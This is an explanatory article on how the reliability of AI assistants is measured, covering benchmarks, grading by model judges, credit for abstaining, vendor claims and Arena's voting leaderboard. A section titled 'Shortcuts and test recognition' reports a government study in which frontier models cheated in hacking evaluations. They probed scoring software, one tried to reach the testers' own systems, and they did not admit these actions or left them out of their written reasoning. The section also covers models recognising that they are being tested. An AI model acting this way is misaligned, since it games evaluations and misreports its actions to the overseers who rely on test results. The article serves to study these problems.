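# Which AI assistant is more reliable, and who can credibly say so

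## What it means to call one AI assistant more reliable than another

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot, is a product that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Someone choosing between them, for a household or a hospital, usually wants to know which one is wrong least often. The companies that make assistants publish test scores, and websites keep public leaderboards, which rank assistants by such scores or by users' votes. Newsrooms, consumer groups and governments also run their own tests, and the results conflict. In autumn 2025, Google's Gemini came last in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, third of six in a test by the British consumer group Which?, and second in one by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, as Euronews (2025) reported.

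All three results can be correct at once. Testers comparing two assistants must choose, often without saying so, whether to test the consumer product or its API, the free version or the paid one, on what date, in which language, and with what sort of question. They also choose what counts as an error, how to treat refusals to answer, and how much worse one error is than another. Most of these choices can change the size of the gap between two assistants, and several can reverse it.

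### Which version, and when

Every assistant contains a model, the trained system that produces the text. The company adds standing instructions (the "system prompt"), filters, web search and sometimes a memory of earlier conversations. One assistant may use several models and switch between them without telling the user. Programmers can reach the models more directly through an API (application programming interface), a connection for software, which may lack the consumer product's search, instructions and filters. Testing through the API is cheap and fast, and many published scores come from such tests.

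In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested whether API scores hold for the chat websites. Between March and May 2026, they asked seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same questions through the API and the website, within seconds of each other. The questions came from nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. API scores were 3.4 percentage points higher on average. The ranking also changed, which is a bigger problem for a buyer. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower on the website (90.8% to 93.9%).

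The API and website rankings agreed more closely when the systems' scores were further apart. On a general knowledge test where all seven systems scored between about 92% and 96%, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.11, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. On a harder test with scores from 12% to 63%, it was 0.96. The small differences that separate the top places on a leaderboard therefore mostly do not carry over from the API to the website. The team also tried adding publicly circulated system prompts and varying the API's settings, but neither reliably closed the accuracy gap between the API and the website. They could not confirm that both used the same model, so part of the gap may come from a difference between models. This uncertainty makes the gap harder to explain, but it matters less to a buyer, because in either case the score is for something other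 than the product on sale.

The price tier raises the same problem. The EBU and BBC tested free versions on default settings because most people probably use those. Wang and colleagues used paid accounts, so neither result can substitute for the other.

The date of a test also matters. The EBU and BBC collected their answers in May and June 2025, when the free ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o. By 16 October, shortly before the study came out, the default was GPT-5. That change was public, but Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit of chatbot interfaces, that companies make many updates silently, so even a model with a fixed name can keep changing.

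Live search is another source of variation, because an assistant that reads the web depends on what its search returns. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, found that ChatGPT drew mainly on editorial and product-review pages when answering shopping questions on the consumer site, but shifted towards manufacturers and brands when answering the same questions through the API. Personal settings matter too. Wang and colleagues turned off memory and chat history and opened a fresh browser for every trial, which is good practice for an experiment but not how people typically use an assistant at home.

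### Which questions, and which errors

In February 2026, Mirac Suzgun and James Zou asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about same-day news, based on reports from BBC services in six languages. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports average accuracy of 79.3% in Hindi and between 88.9% and 91.3% in the other five languages. The models read Hindi well enough, but their searches often missed the Hindi article and returned an English page on the same broad topic, which they then used to answer.

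The type of question mattered far more. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, four leading models scored between 88% and 96%. When the researchers added one false detail to each question, as a person might by misremembering a name, Grok 4 still got 70% right, while GPT-5 got 19%. A buyer who saw only the first set of scores would have thought the four models nearly interchangeable. However, asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice lowered accuracy by 16% to 17% without changing the order of the models.

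How reliable an assistant looks depends on which errors are counted. Factuality is how far an assistant's statements agree with reliable evidence, and a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. A statement can be true and still be unsupported. The journalists in the EBU and BBC study rated both sourcing and accuracy, and they found at least one significant fault in 76% of Gemini's answers, mostly in the sourcing. On factual accuracy alone, Gemini had the fewest significant faults of the four assistants (94 in 675 answers, or 14%, compared with 135 in 678, or 20%, for ChatGPT). The 76% figure should matter to readers who plan to follow the links and check, but the accuracy figure should matter more to those who will simply believe the answer.

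Whether assistants appear to have become more reliable can depend on how one counts abstentions, the cases where an assistant declines to answer or says that it does not know. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports on ten assistants that its analysts prompted with false claims in the news. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of responses repeating the false claim rose from 18% to 35%, while the share of refusals fell from 31% to zero as the assistants took up live web search. If refusals are left out, the share of false answers rose from about 26% to 35%. NewsGuard also publishes a broader fail rate, which counts refusals as failures, and that rate fell from 49% to 35%. Which measure is right depends on what the user does after a refusal, since acting on a falsehood may do much more harm than taking a minute to look elsewhere.

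The last choice is how to weigh errors against each other. In the EBU and BBC study, 81% of answers had some fault, and 45% had one that the journalists judged significant, such as an inaccuracy that could materially mislead a reader. Significant errors also differ in severity. Which? asked how to invest a £25,000 allowance in an ISA, a British tax-free savings account, when the real allowance was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice that could lead a saver to break the tax rules. A plain count of errors gives this advice the same weight as a wrong birthplace. Which? also combined marks for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility into one score out of 100. In any such total, a high mark for clarity can partly offset a low mark for accuracy.

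### Accuracy, safety, capability and popularity

People use "reliable" loosely for several properties, and an assistant can have some of them without others. Safety, for example, concerns harm. Working instructions for making a poison are correct but unsafe, and some false answers are harmless. An assistant that refused every request would be very safe but useless.

Capability is the best a system can do, which is a poor guide to what it will do every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark, tested this with elementary tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed on every repetition and every close variant of a task. An assistant that is right 97% of the time, with its errors falling at random,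 will answer ten questions without a mistake only about 74% of the time.

Popularity is also distinct from reliability. ChatGPT was the most used tool in Which?'s survey and came second from bottom in its test. Of the people who searched the web with AI, 47% trusted the results to a "great" or "reasonable" extent, and among frequent users the figure was 65%. Using the tools may increase trust, or people who trust them may use them more, but neither would be evidence that the answers were good. An assistant can also please people by misleading them. One benchmark in Wang and colleagues' study measures sycophancy, the habit of siding with the user. The tester presents a personal dispute, then a version with the moral roles reversed, and counts how often the model backs the person asking in both versions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28 points better on this benchmark through the API than on the website,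 the largest gap in the study.

### Chance

Models generate their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer and then a wrong one, and a single test may make an assistant look more or less reliable than it is. Wang and colleagues asked each question five times. On the websites, two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time; for GPT 5.4 Thinking, the figure was 90.9%. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and titled its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*.

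Even if an assistant always answered the same question the same way, its test score would depend partly on luck, because a test uses only a sample of the questions people might ask, and a different sample would have produced a different score. This is called sampling error. A confidence interval shows how large it is by giving the range of true values that fits the measured score, given the number of questions. If an assistant gets 28 out of 40 questions right, its score is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to a little over 80%. The "95%" is the method's success rate. If a tester repeated the exercise many times with fresh questions and calculated the interval each time, about 95 out of 100 intervals would contain the true figure. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many questions.

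The same arithmetic applies to the accuracy figures from the EBU and BBC. Gemini had significant inaccuracies in 14% of its answers, with an interval of roughly 11% to 17%, and ChatGPT in 20%, with an interval of 17% to 23%, so the difference between them is probably real. Perplexity, a search-based assistant, had them in 16%, and Gemini's lead over it could easily be due to chance. These intervals are too narrow, because the 675 answers came from only 30 questions, which broadcasters asked in 14 languages, and an assistant that gets a question wrong in French may well get it wrong in German. Confidence intervals also don't account for careless grading or for testing the wrong version of an assistant.

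### Who is in a position to judge

Users of an AI assistant often cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, even afterwards. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise a study and reading that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study had not looked at memory, and Illingworth noticed the error because of having written it. Most people ask about things they do not already know, and a precise figure makes a false claim look checked. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, the second International AI Safety Report found that people follow wrong advice from automated systems because they overlook the warning signs or think the system's judgement better than their own. Users do discover some mistakes later, but one person's handful of bad experiences is a very small sample.

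Users therefore have to rely on someone else's judgement, which economists study as the problem of certification. The vendor knows the product best and has the most to gain from a good score, though self-interest does not always decide the result. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that two models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, finished ahead of Google's best on Google DeepMind's own exam. A rival has the skill to find faults but benefits from a bad score. Users can vote, but mostly on what they like. Newsrooms know when an assistant has garbled their reporting, but they also stand to lose readers to it. Consumer groups test what ordinary customers get. An auditor may see inside the company but is paid by it. Governments can sometimes obtain access that nobody else has, but they have their own policies to defend. Courts can compel evidence,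 but slowly and only about claims that someone has sued over. In August 2026 Full Fact wrote that no independent public-interest body yet tested these services systematically, and gave this as its reason for starting to build a benchmark.

A credible judge must know the subject well enough to recognise a wrong answer, and enough statistics to tell when a difference between assistants is not meaningful. The judge must have access to the version of the product that people use, and must be independent of those being judged, with no ties of ownership or payment and no rivalry with them. The judge's work must also be open to checking, so that an outsider can see the questions, answers and grading and work out whether the conclusion follows.

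It is hard to pass all four at once. A tester usually needs the vendor's consent to get more access than customers have, which gives the tester a reason to stay on good terms with the vendor. Publishing every question lets outsiders check the work but also lets vendors train their next models on the answers. Kelly and colleagues released about a fifth of their prompts and held back the rest.

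## Fixed question sets scored by vendors and by outside testers

Most published figures for an assistant's accuracy come from factuality benchmarks. A tester collects questions with known answers, runs them through each model, usually via the API, and counts the right answers. The method is cheap enough to repeat for every new model and, unlike a ranking by users' votes, it checks answers against evidence. The score still depends on decisions not visible in the headline number, such as which questions the tester threw out and how much credit a model gets for saying it does not know.

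### Writing the questions

OpenAI introduced SimpleQA, one of the best-known sets, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). The set contains 4,326 short questions, such as when an Algerian painter was born, and each has one answer. OpenAI kept the questions short because a long answer can contain dozens of claims, all of which would need checking. It acknowledged that a model's accuracy on short questions may not carry over to long answers.

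Ten months later a Google team found many faults in the set. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) counted 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, and some of the reference answers were wrong. The team kept one question per source page, removed near-duplicates, evened out the topics and dropped questions on which sources disagreed. It also dropped questions whose source pages belonged to publishers that restrict AI companies' use of their sites, which removed 30% of the questions left at that stage.

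Gemini 2.5 Pro's score moved between 54.0 and 58.4 during the cleaning, although the model never changed. The test had become easier as a result, so the team finished by discarding questions that all the leading models got right. That left 1,000 questions and lowered the score to 55.6. This makes sense for testers, because a test that every model passes cannot rank the models. But it makes the absolute score nearly useless to a buyer, because a model that fails almost half of these questions may fail far fewer of the ones people ask every day.

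The difficulty filter can also bias the ranking. When several questions shared a source, Haas and colleagues preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. This puts three companies at a disadvantage rather than one, but a company whose models were not used in the filter, such as xAI, may still gain slightly.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and publishes rankings, automated most of the question writing for its test. The test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. A software agent drafts each question from an authoritative source, then revises or rejects it, and people review the results. One draft question, about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, had many correct answers, so the revised version specifies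 a Privy Council case from 2020.

These sets test what a model can recall without help. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) presents a broader suite from Google, which averages scores on four tests: answering from memory, answering with a search tool, answering questions about an image, and writing a long response that sticks to a supplied document. Vectara, which sells document-search software to businesses, runs only a test similar to the last of these. It gives each model articles to summarise and measures how often the summaries contain material that the articles do not support. A model needs little knowledge of the world to do well on this test, so Vectara's ranking is more useful to someone who wants a contract summarised than to someone who wants to know a date.

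### Marking the answers

For AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis gives the model no search tool and tells it to answer only if it is confident. Few people give that instruction at home, so an assistant may guess more in ordinary use than on the test. A second model then compares each answer with the reference answer and marks it correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the reference answer is 24.8, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. Testing 36 models on 6,000 questions produced 216,000 answers, far too many to mark by hand. To grade the answers, the company chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with human markers more closely than three alternatives did, including GPT-5.

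Even short answers can be hard to mark consistently. Haas and colleagues had SimpleQA's original judge mark the same responses ten times each, then read the ones on which its marks varied most. One question asked how many stars an hour the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify by 1913. The reference answer was 200, and a model had replied that Cannon managed three a minute, or 180 an hour. Another asked how long a character in a television drama had worked in one department, and a model replied that the show gives no exact figure. The judge's marks varied on whether that counted as an attempt to answer. The team fixed the problem with numbers by writing down an acceptable range for each answer, but there is no similarly simple fix for half-refusals.

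Marking long answers is harder. For the image test in FACTS, people first list the essential facts, and the judge checks that a response covers most of them and contradicts nothing. One response included all four essential facts about a mural but failed because it said the artist's name was in white inside the painting, when it is in black below it. Cheng and colleagues compared the judge with human markers. When the judge reported a contradiction, the humans agreed about 63% of the time, and the judge missed about 22% of the contradictions the humans found. The test's published margin of error, about 3.5 points either way, does not account for the judge's mistakes.

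Some of the judge's mistakes depend on style and so favour some models over others, which distorts the ranking more than evenly spread mistakes would. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, explains that longer answers score higher on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers for clinicians, because they have more chances to include the points on the marking list. OpenAI therefore deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which lowers GPT-5.5's score from 57.2 to 51.8.

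When a judge compares two answers side by side, their order can also affect its choice. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists a test of this position bias in 27 models, the best of which had an "order flip" rate of 19.8%. Testers can cancel out much of this bias by running every comparison in both orders. A judge may also favour prose that resembles its own, which is harder to correct. According to OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, the company used its own GPT-5.4 to mark the Claude models on HealthBench Professional. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4. The ranking may well be right, but it would be more credible if the judge had come from a third company.

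### Credit for not answering

Suppose two assistants, A and B, are asked the same 100 questions. A answers all of them and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. B gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and declines the other 40.

| Measure | A | B | Ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy: right answers out of all questions | 60% | 50% | A |
| Errors per attempt: wrong answers out of those given | 40% | 17% | B |
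| Right minus wrong | 20 | 40 | B |
| SimpleQA's F1 score | 60 | 62.5 | B |
| Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate | 100% | 20% | B |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly. For B these are 50% and 83.3%, which gives 2 × 50 × 83.3 ÷ (50 + 83.3) = 62.5. Artificial Analysis defines its hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all the questions the model did not get right. A never declines to answer, so all its misses are wrong answers and its rate is 100%, even though it is right more often than B.

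Which assistant is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a refusal 0, and a wrong answer minus *k*. A then scores 60 − 40*k* and B scores 50 − 10*k*, so A leads when *k* is below one third and B leads when it is above. A suits someone preparing for a pub quiz, who loses nothing by a wrong guess, while B suits someone checking a drug dose. Tests scored on accuracy alone set *k* at zero, so a guess can only help, and a vendor that trains its models to do well on them will tend to get models that guess.

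Jackson and colleagues set *k* at 1, so their index is 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions, and a model scores above zero only if it is right more often than wrong. In November 2025 Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus came first on the index, with a score of only 4.8, because it gave fewer wrong answers. Its accuracy was 36%. Jackson and colleagues point out a flaw in the index, which is that a model that declined every question would score zero, enough to place fourth of the 36 models.

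In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their own safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results that August. On OpenAI's hallucination tests, which allowed no web browsing, Anthropic's Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far fewer and gave more wrong answers. OpenAI took the refusals as a sign that the Claude models recognised their own uncertainty, but said that so many refusals made them less useful and that their accuracy was still low when they did answer. Each company chose the questions it used to test its competitor, but OpenAI still published a result that wasn't especially flattering to its own models.

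Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 declines certain scientific questions as a safety measure, and Anthropic offers an optional fallback that passes them to an older model. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI ran GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with this fallback on. Fable 5 scored 93.18% and came second. When Vals AI counted the refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and the model dropped to 94th place. Which score is relevant to a customer depends on whether they turn the fallback on.

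### Scores in late 2026

As of early November 2026, a different model led each of the three measures in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score (right minus wrong) with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon, also from Google, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but was not in the top three on net score.

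The published figures are enough to estimate how the two leaders' answers broke down. Fable 5.1 got 68% right with a net score of 46, so it got about 22% wrong and left about 10% unanswered or partly answered. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11%, which means it got about 59% right and under 5% wrong, with the rest unanswered or partly answered. These results are close to those of A and B in the example. Fable 5.1 is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, and Carbon is better if it does more.

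A low hallucination rate is weak evidence of reliability by itself. An earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, from about September, ranked MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, first on this measure, with a rate of 1%. A model that small would get most expert questions wrong if it tried to answer them, so it could only reach 1% by declining almost all of those.

The lead changes quickly. Artificial Analysis recorded Gemini 3.1 Pro in first place in about April with a net score of 33, and GPT-6 Astra was first in about September with 44. Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 4 Carbon also led within the same year, making four leaders from three companies. A buyer who signs an annual contract with the current leader will probably see another model overtake it before the contract ends.

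Rankings also differ from one benchmark to another. Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first of 36 models on AA-Omniscience in November 2025 and eleventh of 15 on FACTS a month later. FACTS scores its tests by accuracy, so refusals get no points, and unaided recall is only one of its four tests. Within FACTS, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1% on sticking to a document and 30.6% on recall. Gemini 3 Pro led overall with 68.8, but the older Gemini 2.5 Pro beat it on sticking to a document by 74.2% to 69.0%, a gap larger than the margins of error. The overall gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro in second place and GPT-5 in third was only 0.3 points, which is too small to be meaningful.

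By March 2026, models from different companies led different tests within FACTS. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) ranked GPT-5.2 first on sticking to a document (76%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro first on search (86%) and recall (79%). A buyer who needs only one of these skills would not see this difference in an average of the tests.

### What vendors publish about their own models

Vendors' launch documents mostly compare a new model with the company's previous one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026), the May announcement of a new default model for ChatGPT, claims 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on questions about subjects like medicine, law and finance. The announcement does not give the underlying rates, so the fall could be from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to just under 1%, a large difference for a patient relying on the answers.

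OpenAI reported a rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra on an internal hallucination benchmark, compared with 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave no figures for Claude or Gemini, though it could presumably have tested Claude, since it ran the Claude models itself on several other tests in the same tables. The results are decent evidence that Astra hallucinates less than Sol, at least on that test, but they don't show how it compares with rival models.

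Only vendors can collect their customers' conversations as evidence. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. For Astra, OpenAI found large improvements both in how often the model made any error in such conversations and in how often it repeated the error the user had reported. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to hallucination, so the error rates are much higher than in normal use. The selection also favours the new model, because users flagged errors that earlier models had made. The set therefore contains many of the old models' weak points and may contain few of the new one's.

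OpenAI has come closer to measuring an everyday error rate by using prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. According to Aigazine, a trade website reporting on the GPT-5.2 system card, a model judge with web access rated 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims as wrong and found at least one major error in 5.8% of its responses. The second figure is higher because a response usually contains many claims. GPT-5.1 Thinking had done worse than the older GPT-5 Thinking on both measures (1.5% versus 1.1% of claims, and 8.8% versus 7.3% of responses), so a newer version is not always more accurate.

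GPT-5 did much worse on FACTS, where it got 44% of the recall questions wrong. Google chose hard questions and allowed no search, while most of what people ask ChatGPT is easier. A buyer wants the error rate for everyday use, but only OpenAI can check whether the prompts behind these numbers resemble that use.

Anthropic emphasizes abstention more. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had the lowest rate of wrong answers, 12.1%, on a multilingual test called ECLeKTic. It also answered "Unsure" 55.2% of the time, so it answered about a third of the questions correctly. On questions with a false premise, the model rejected the premise 80.0% of the time, against 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic made that test harder, so these figures cannot be compared with those in its earlier system cards.

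### Old questions and favourable settings

An honestly reported score can still mislead. The best-known reason is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data contains the test's own questions or answers. The model can then do well on the test even if it can answer little else about the subject. Contamination is easy to confuse with ordinary training on the facts being tested. Google deliberately took the answers for its FACTS recall test from Wikipedia because it wanted facts that were probably in every model's training data.

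OpenAI's September launch figures show how far a score can fall on new material. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%. OpenAI was concerned that the models might have been exposed to the older flaws before, so it built a second version from flaws found between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on this version and Sol 5.5%. The new flaws may also be harder, so the drop can't be attributed to contamination alone. Astra led on both versions, but Sol's score fell from about four-fifths of Astra's to about a seventh.

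Settings can affect a score as much as the questions do. OpenAI's launch tables give each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, although customers may use a lower one. OpenAI also notes that the models ran in a research environment or through the API, and that ChatGPT's output may differ slightly. The launch page gives Astra 63.4 on HealthBench Professional, but the system card now gives 64.7 because OpenAI corrected a misconfigured run.

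The most contestable comparison on the launch page is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player must work out. OpenAI's table shows 99.9% for Astra and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. According to a footnote, OpenAI ran Astra with its own harness, the software that connects a model to a test, and changed two settings "to better match real-world performance". The footnote mentions no such change for Claude. R&D World, a trade publication, describes what OpenAI added as an OpenAI-specific adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next. ARC Prize, which runs the test, also labels the 99.9% as an adapter result in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

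According to ARC Prize, the adapter lets the model reuse its earlier work, which should help in a game whose rules it has to figure out as it plays. A chart that compares one model's score with the adapter to a rival's score without it reflects the adapter as well as the model, though OpenAI has a fair point that customers should judge a model by how it performs in real use.

### Shortcuts and test recognition

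A model can also pass a test by cheating. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of cheating in its own cybersecurity tests. It defines cheating as reaching the goal through an action that is against the rules or outside the task. The models had to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system, within set limits. AISI used another model to read the records of each run and label violations, after checking this monitor against examples that people had identified.

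Every model tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's chart: 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI treats these as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed cases. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4 is about 11% to 17%. If the other models had a similar number of runs, the difference between the highest and lowest rates is probably real, but differences between adjacent rates may be due to chance.

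The models cheated by searching the internet for solutions, targeting systems outside the task, or probing the scoring software for the answer. A configuration mistake made one task impossible, and the model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. More capable models did not cheat more often. AISI concludes that the way a company trains its models has a large influence on the cheating rate, which means a vendor can change it.

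When asked what they had done, the models did not consistently admit to the attempts, and they described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much more reliable. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning at all for 87% of its cheating actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the violation in 40% of cases.

AISI's results concern hacking tasks, where a model has tools and room to improvise. SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience give the model no tools, so it can't break into anything. A factuality test that allows web search is more exposed, because an ordinary search can turn up a published answer key.

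Test recognition, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, is harder to rule out. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in use, as the software in some diesel cars did in emissions tests. OpenAI searches Astra's written reasoning for passages about how someone will grade or monitor its work, and treats it as more serious when the model acts on such thoughts in a way that undermines the result. This search can only find what the model writes down, and OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's. OpenAI lists awareness of being tested among the limits on its own safety findings. Short factual questions are easy to recognise as a test. Recognising the test cannot help a model recall a fact it never learned, but it could make the model more careful about guessing.

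### Private questions, fresh questions and reading the transcripts

The usual defence against contamination is to keep some of the questions private. Artificial Analysis publishes only part of its set, and a model trained on the public questions should score higher on those than on the private ones. When version 1.1 came out in October 2026, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on the two parts and found a correlation of 0.991, with scores on the public questions 0.2 points lower on average. That is good evidence against widespread memorising of the public questions, though an average could hide one or two models that had memorised them.

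Keeping questions private also has drawbacks. Haas and colleagues could repair SimpleQA only because OpenAI had published it. Google holds the private questions for FACTS, and its Gemini models took the first two places in the first FACTS table. Kaggle, the data-science platform that runs the tests, also belongs to Google. Nothing suggests that Google has misused the questions, but its rivals have to take that on trust. Private questions also aren't entirely private, since a tester who uses a vendor's API has to send them to the vendor's servers.

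Fresh questions avoid some of these problems, because a model cannot have trained on something that happened last week. But they take continual work to write and check, and they make new scores hard to compare with earlier ones. Most models' scores fell when version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience dropped questions that had become too easy, so the difference between an old score and a new one does not measure a year's progress.

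The main defence against shortcuts is to read what the model did. AISI has people review the transcripts for all its published capability tests and believes that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has improved its results in them through undetected cheating. Reviewing transcripts slows testing, while vendors release models quickly and want results before launch. Sometimes the review comes too late to save the result, as when cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent testing organisation. Reviewers also depend on what the vendor lets them see, and even AISI did not have full access to the written reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

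## Rankings built from users' votes

A ranking built from votes has no answer key that a company could train its models on. The best known is Arena, a website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was called LMArena before it took its current name. Visitors ask their own questions, compare the answers of two unnamed models and pick the better one. By June 2026 they had cast more than 10 million votes (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*).

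Many people read the result as a general ranking of AI quality. *The Evolution of Global AI LM Rankings* (2026), a table from the Japanese bank MUFG, uses Arena's votes to list the world's top five models each July since 2023. The votes measure which answers users prefer rather than how accurate those answers are, and companies have been able to raise their scores without improving the products they sell.

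### From a vote to a score

*Chatbot Arena* (2024), the site's founding paper, describes the procedure. A visitor types a question, and two randomly chosen models answer it anonymously, side by side. The site reveals the models' names only after the visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie. Hiding the names keeps brand loyalty out of the vote, and visitors ask questions of their own choosing.

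Counting each model's wins would be unfair, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look strong. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also ranks players in sports and video games. It gives each model *i* a positive strength π*ᵢ* and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*)

A model with three times another's strength should therefore win three out of four votes against it. Arena's software searches for the strengths that best fit all the votes at once. Beating a strong opponent raises a model's strength more than beating a weak one, and the software can use shared opponents to compare two models that never faced each other.

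Arena publishes the strengths on a logarithmic scale borrowed from chess, where a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. For a gap of *D* points, the stronger model's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)). On a page comparing models by price, Arena gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a score of 1506 and GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, 1475. The gap of 31 points gives Fable 5 a 54% chance of winning, if a tie counts as half a win. Voters would therefore have preferred GLM-5.3-Flash nearly half the time, although its listed price was $0.21 per million tokens (words or parts of words) and Fable 5's was $40. A small model on the same page scored 1280, and Fable 5 should beat it 79% of the time.

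The scores also have margins of error. CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena*, a copy of the leaderboard from spring 2026, lists two versions of Claude Opus 4.6 at the top with 1502 and 1501, each plus or minus 6 points, based on 12,000 to 13,000 votes. To show near-ties, Arena now publishes a "rank spread" beside each model's rank. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own, so the two Opus versions would tie on this measure. If every margin were 6 points, two models' scores would have to differ by more than 12 points for their intervals not to overlap. A model with a 12-point lead would win only about 52% of the votes between the two.

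The method can go wrong when some models appear in many more comparisons than others. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that Bradley-Terry rankings were accurate only when comparisons were spread evenly across the models, and that otherwise a new model could look stronger than it was. Glicko, a system used in e-sports, gave more consistent results. Arena shows some models more often than others but reweights the votes to compensate.

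### What people vote for

Arena's voters choose the answer they prefer, whether or not it is correct (The Next Web, 2026). They can catch some errors, such as code that doesn't run, but they may miss a false date because it looks much like a true one.

*Style Over Substance* (2025) tested this problem by having people and model judges grade answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. When graders scored accuracy separately from other qualities, the model judges improved, but the crowd workers did not improve significantly. This suggests that the crowd workers were missing the errors, since scoring accuracy separately would have helped if they had noticed the errors but forgiven them.

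Arena's staff investigated the effect of style after GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked surprisingly high and Claude surprisingly low. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added four features to the ranking calculation: the differences between the two answers in length and in their numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. Each feature gets its own coefficient, as if it were another competitor. If longer answers tend to win regardless of which model wrote them, that advantage is counted in the length coefficient instead of the models' scores.

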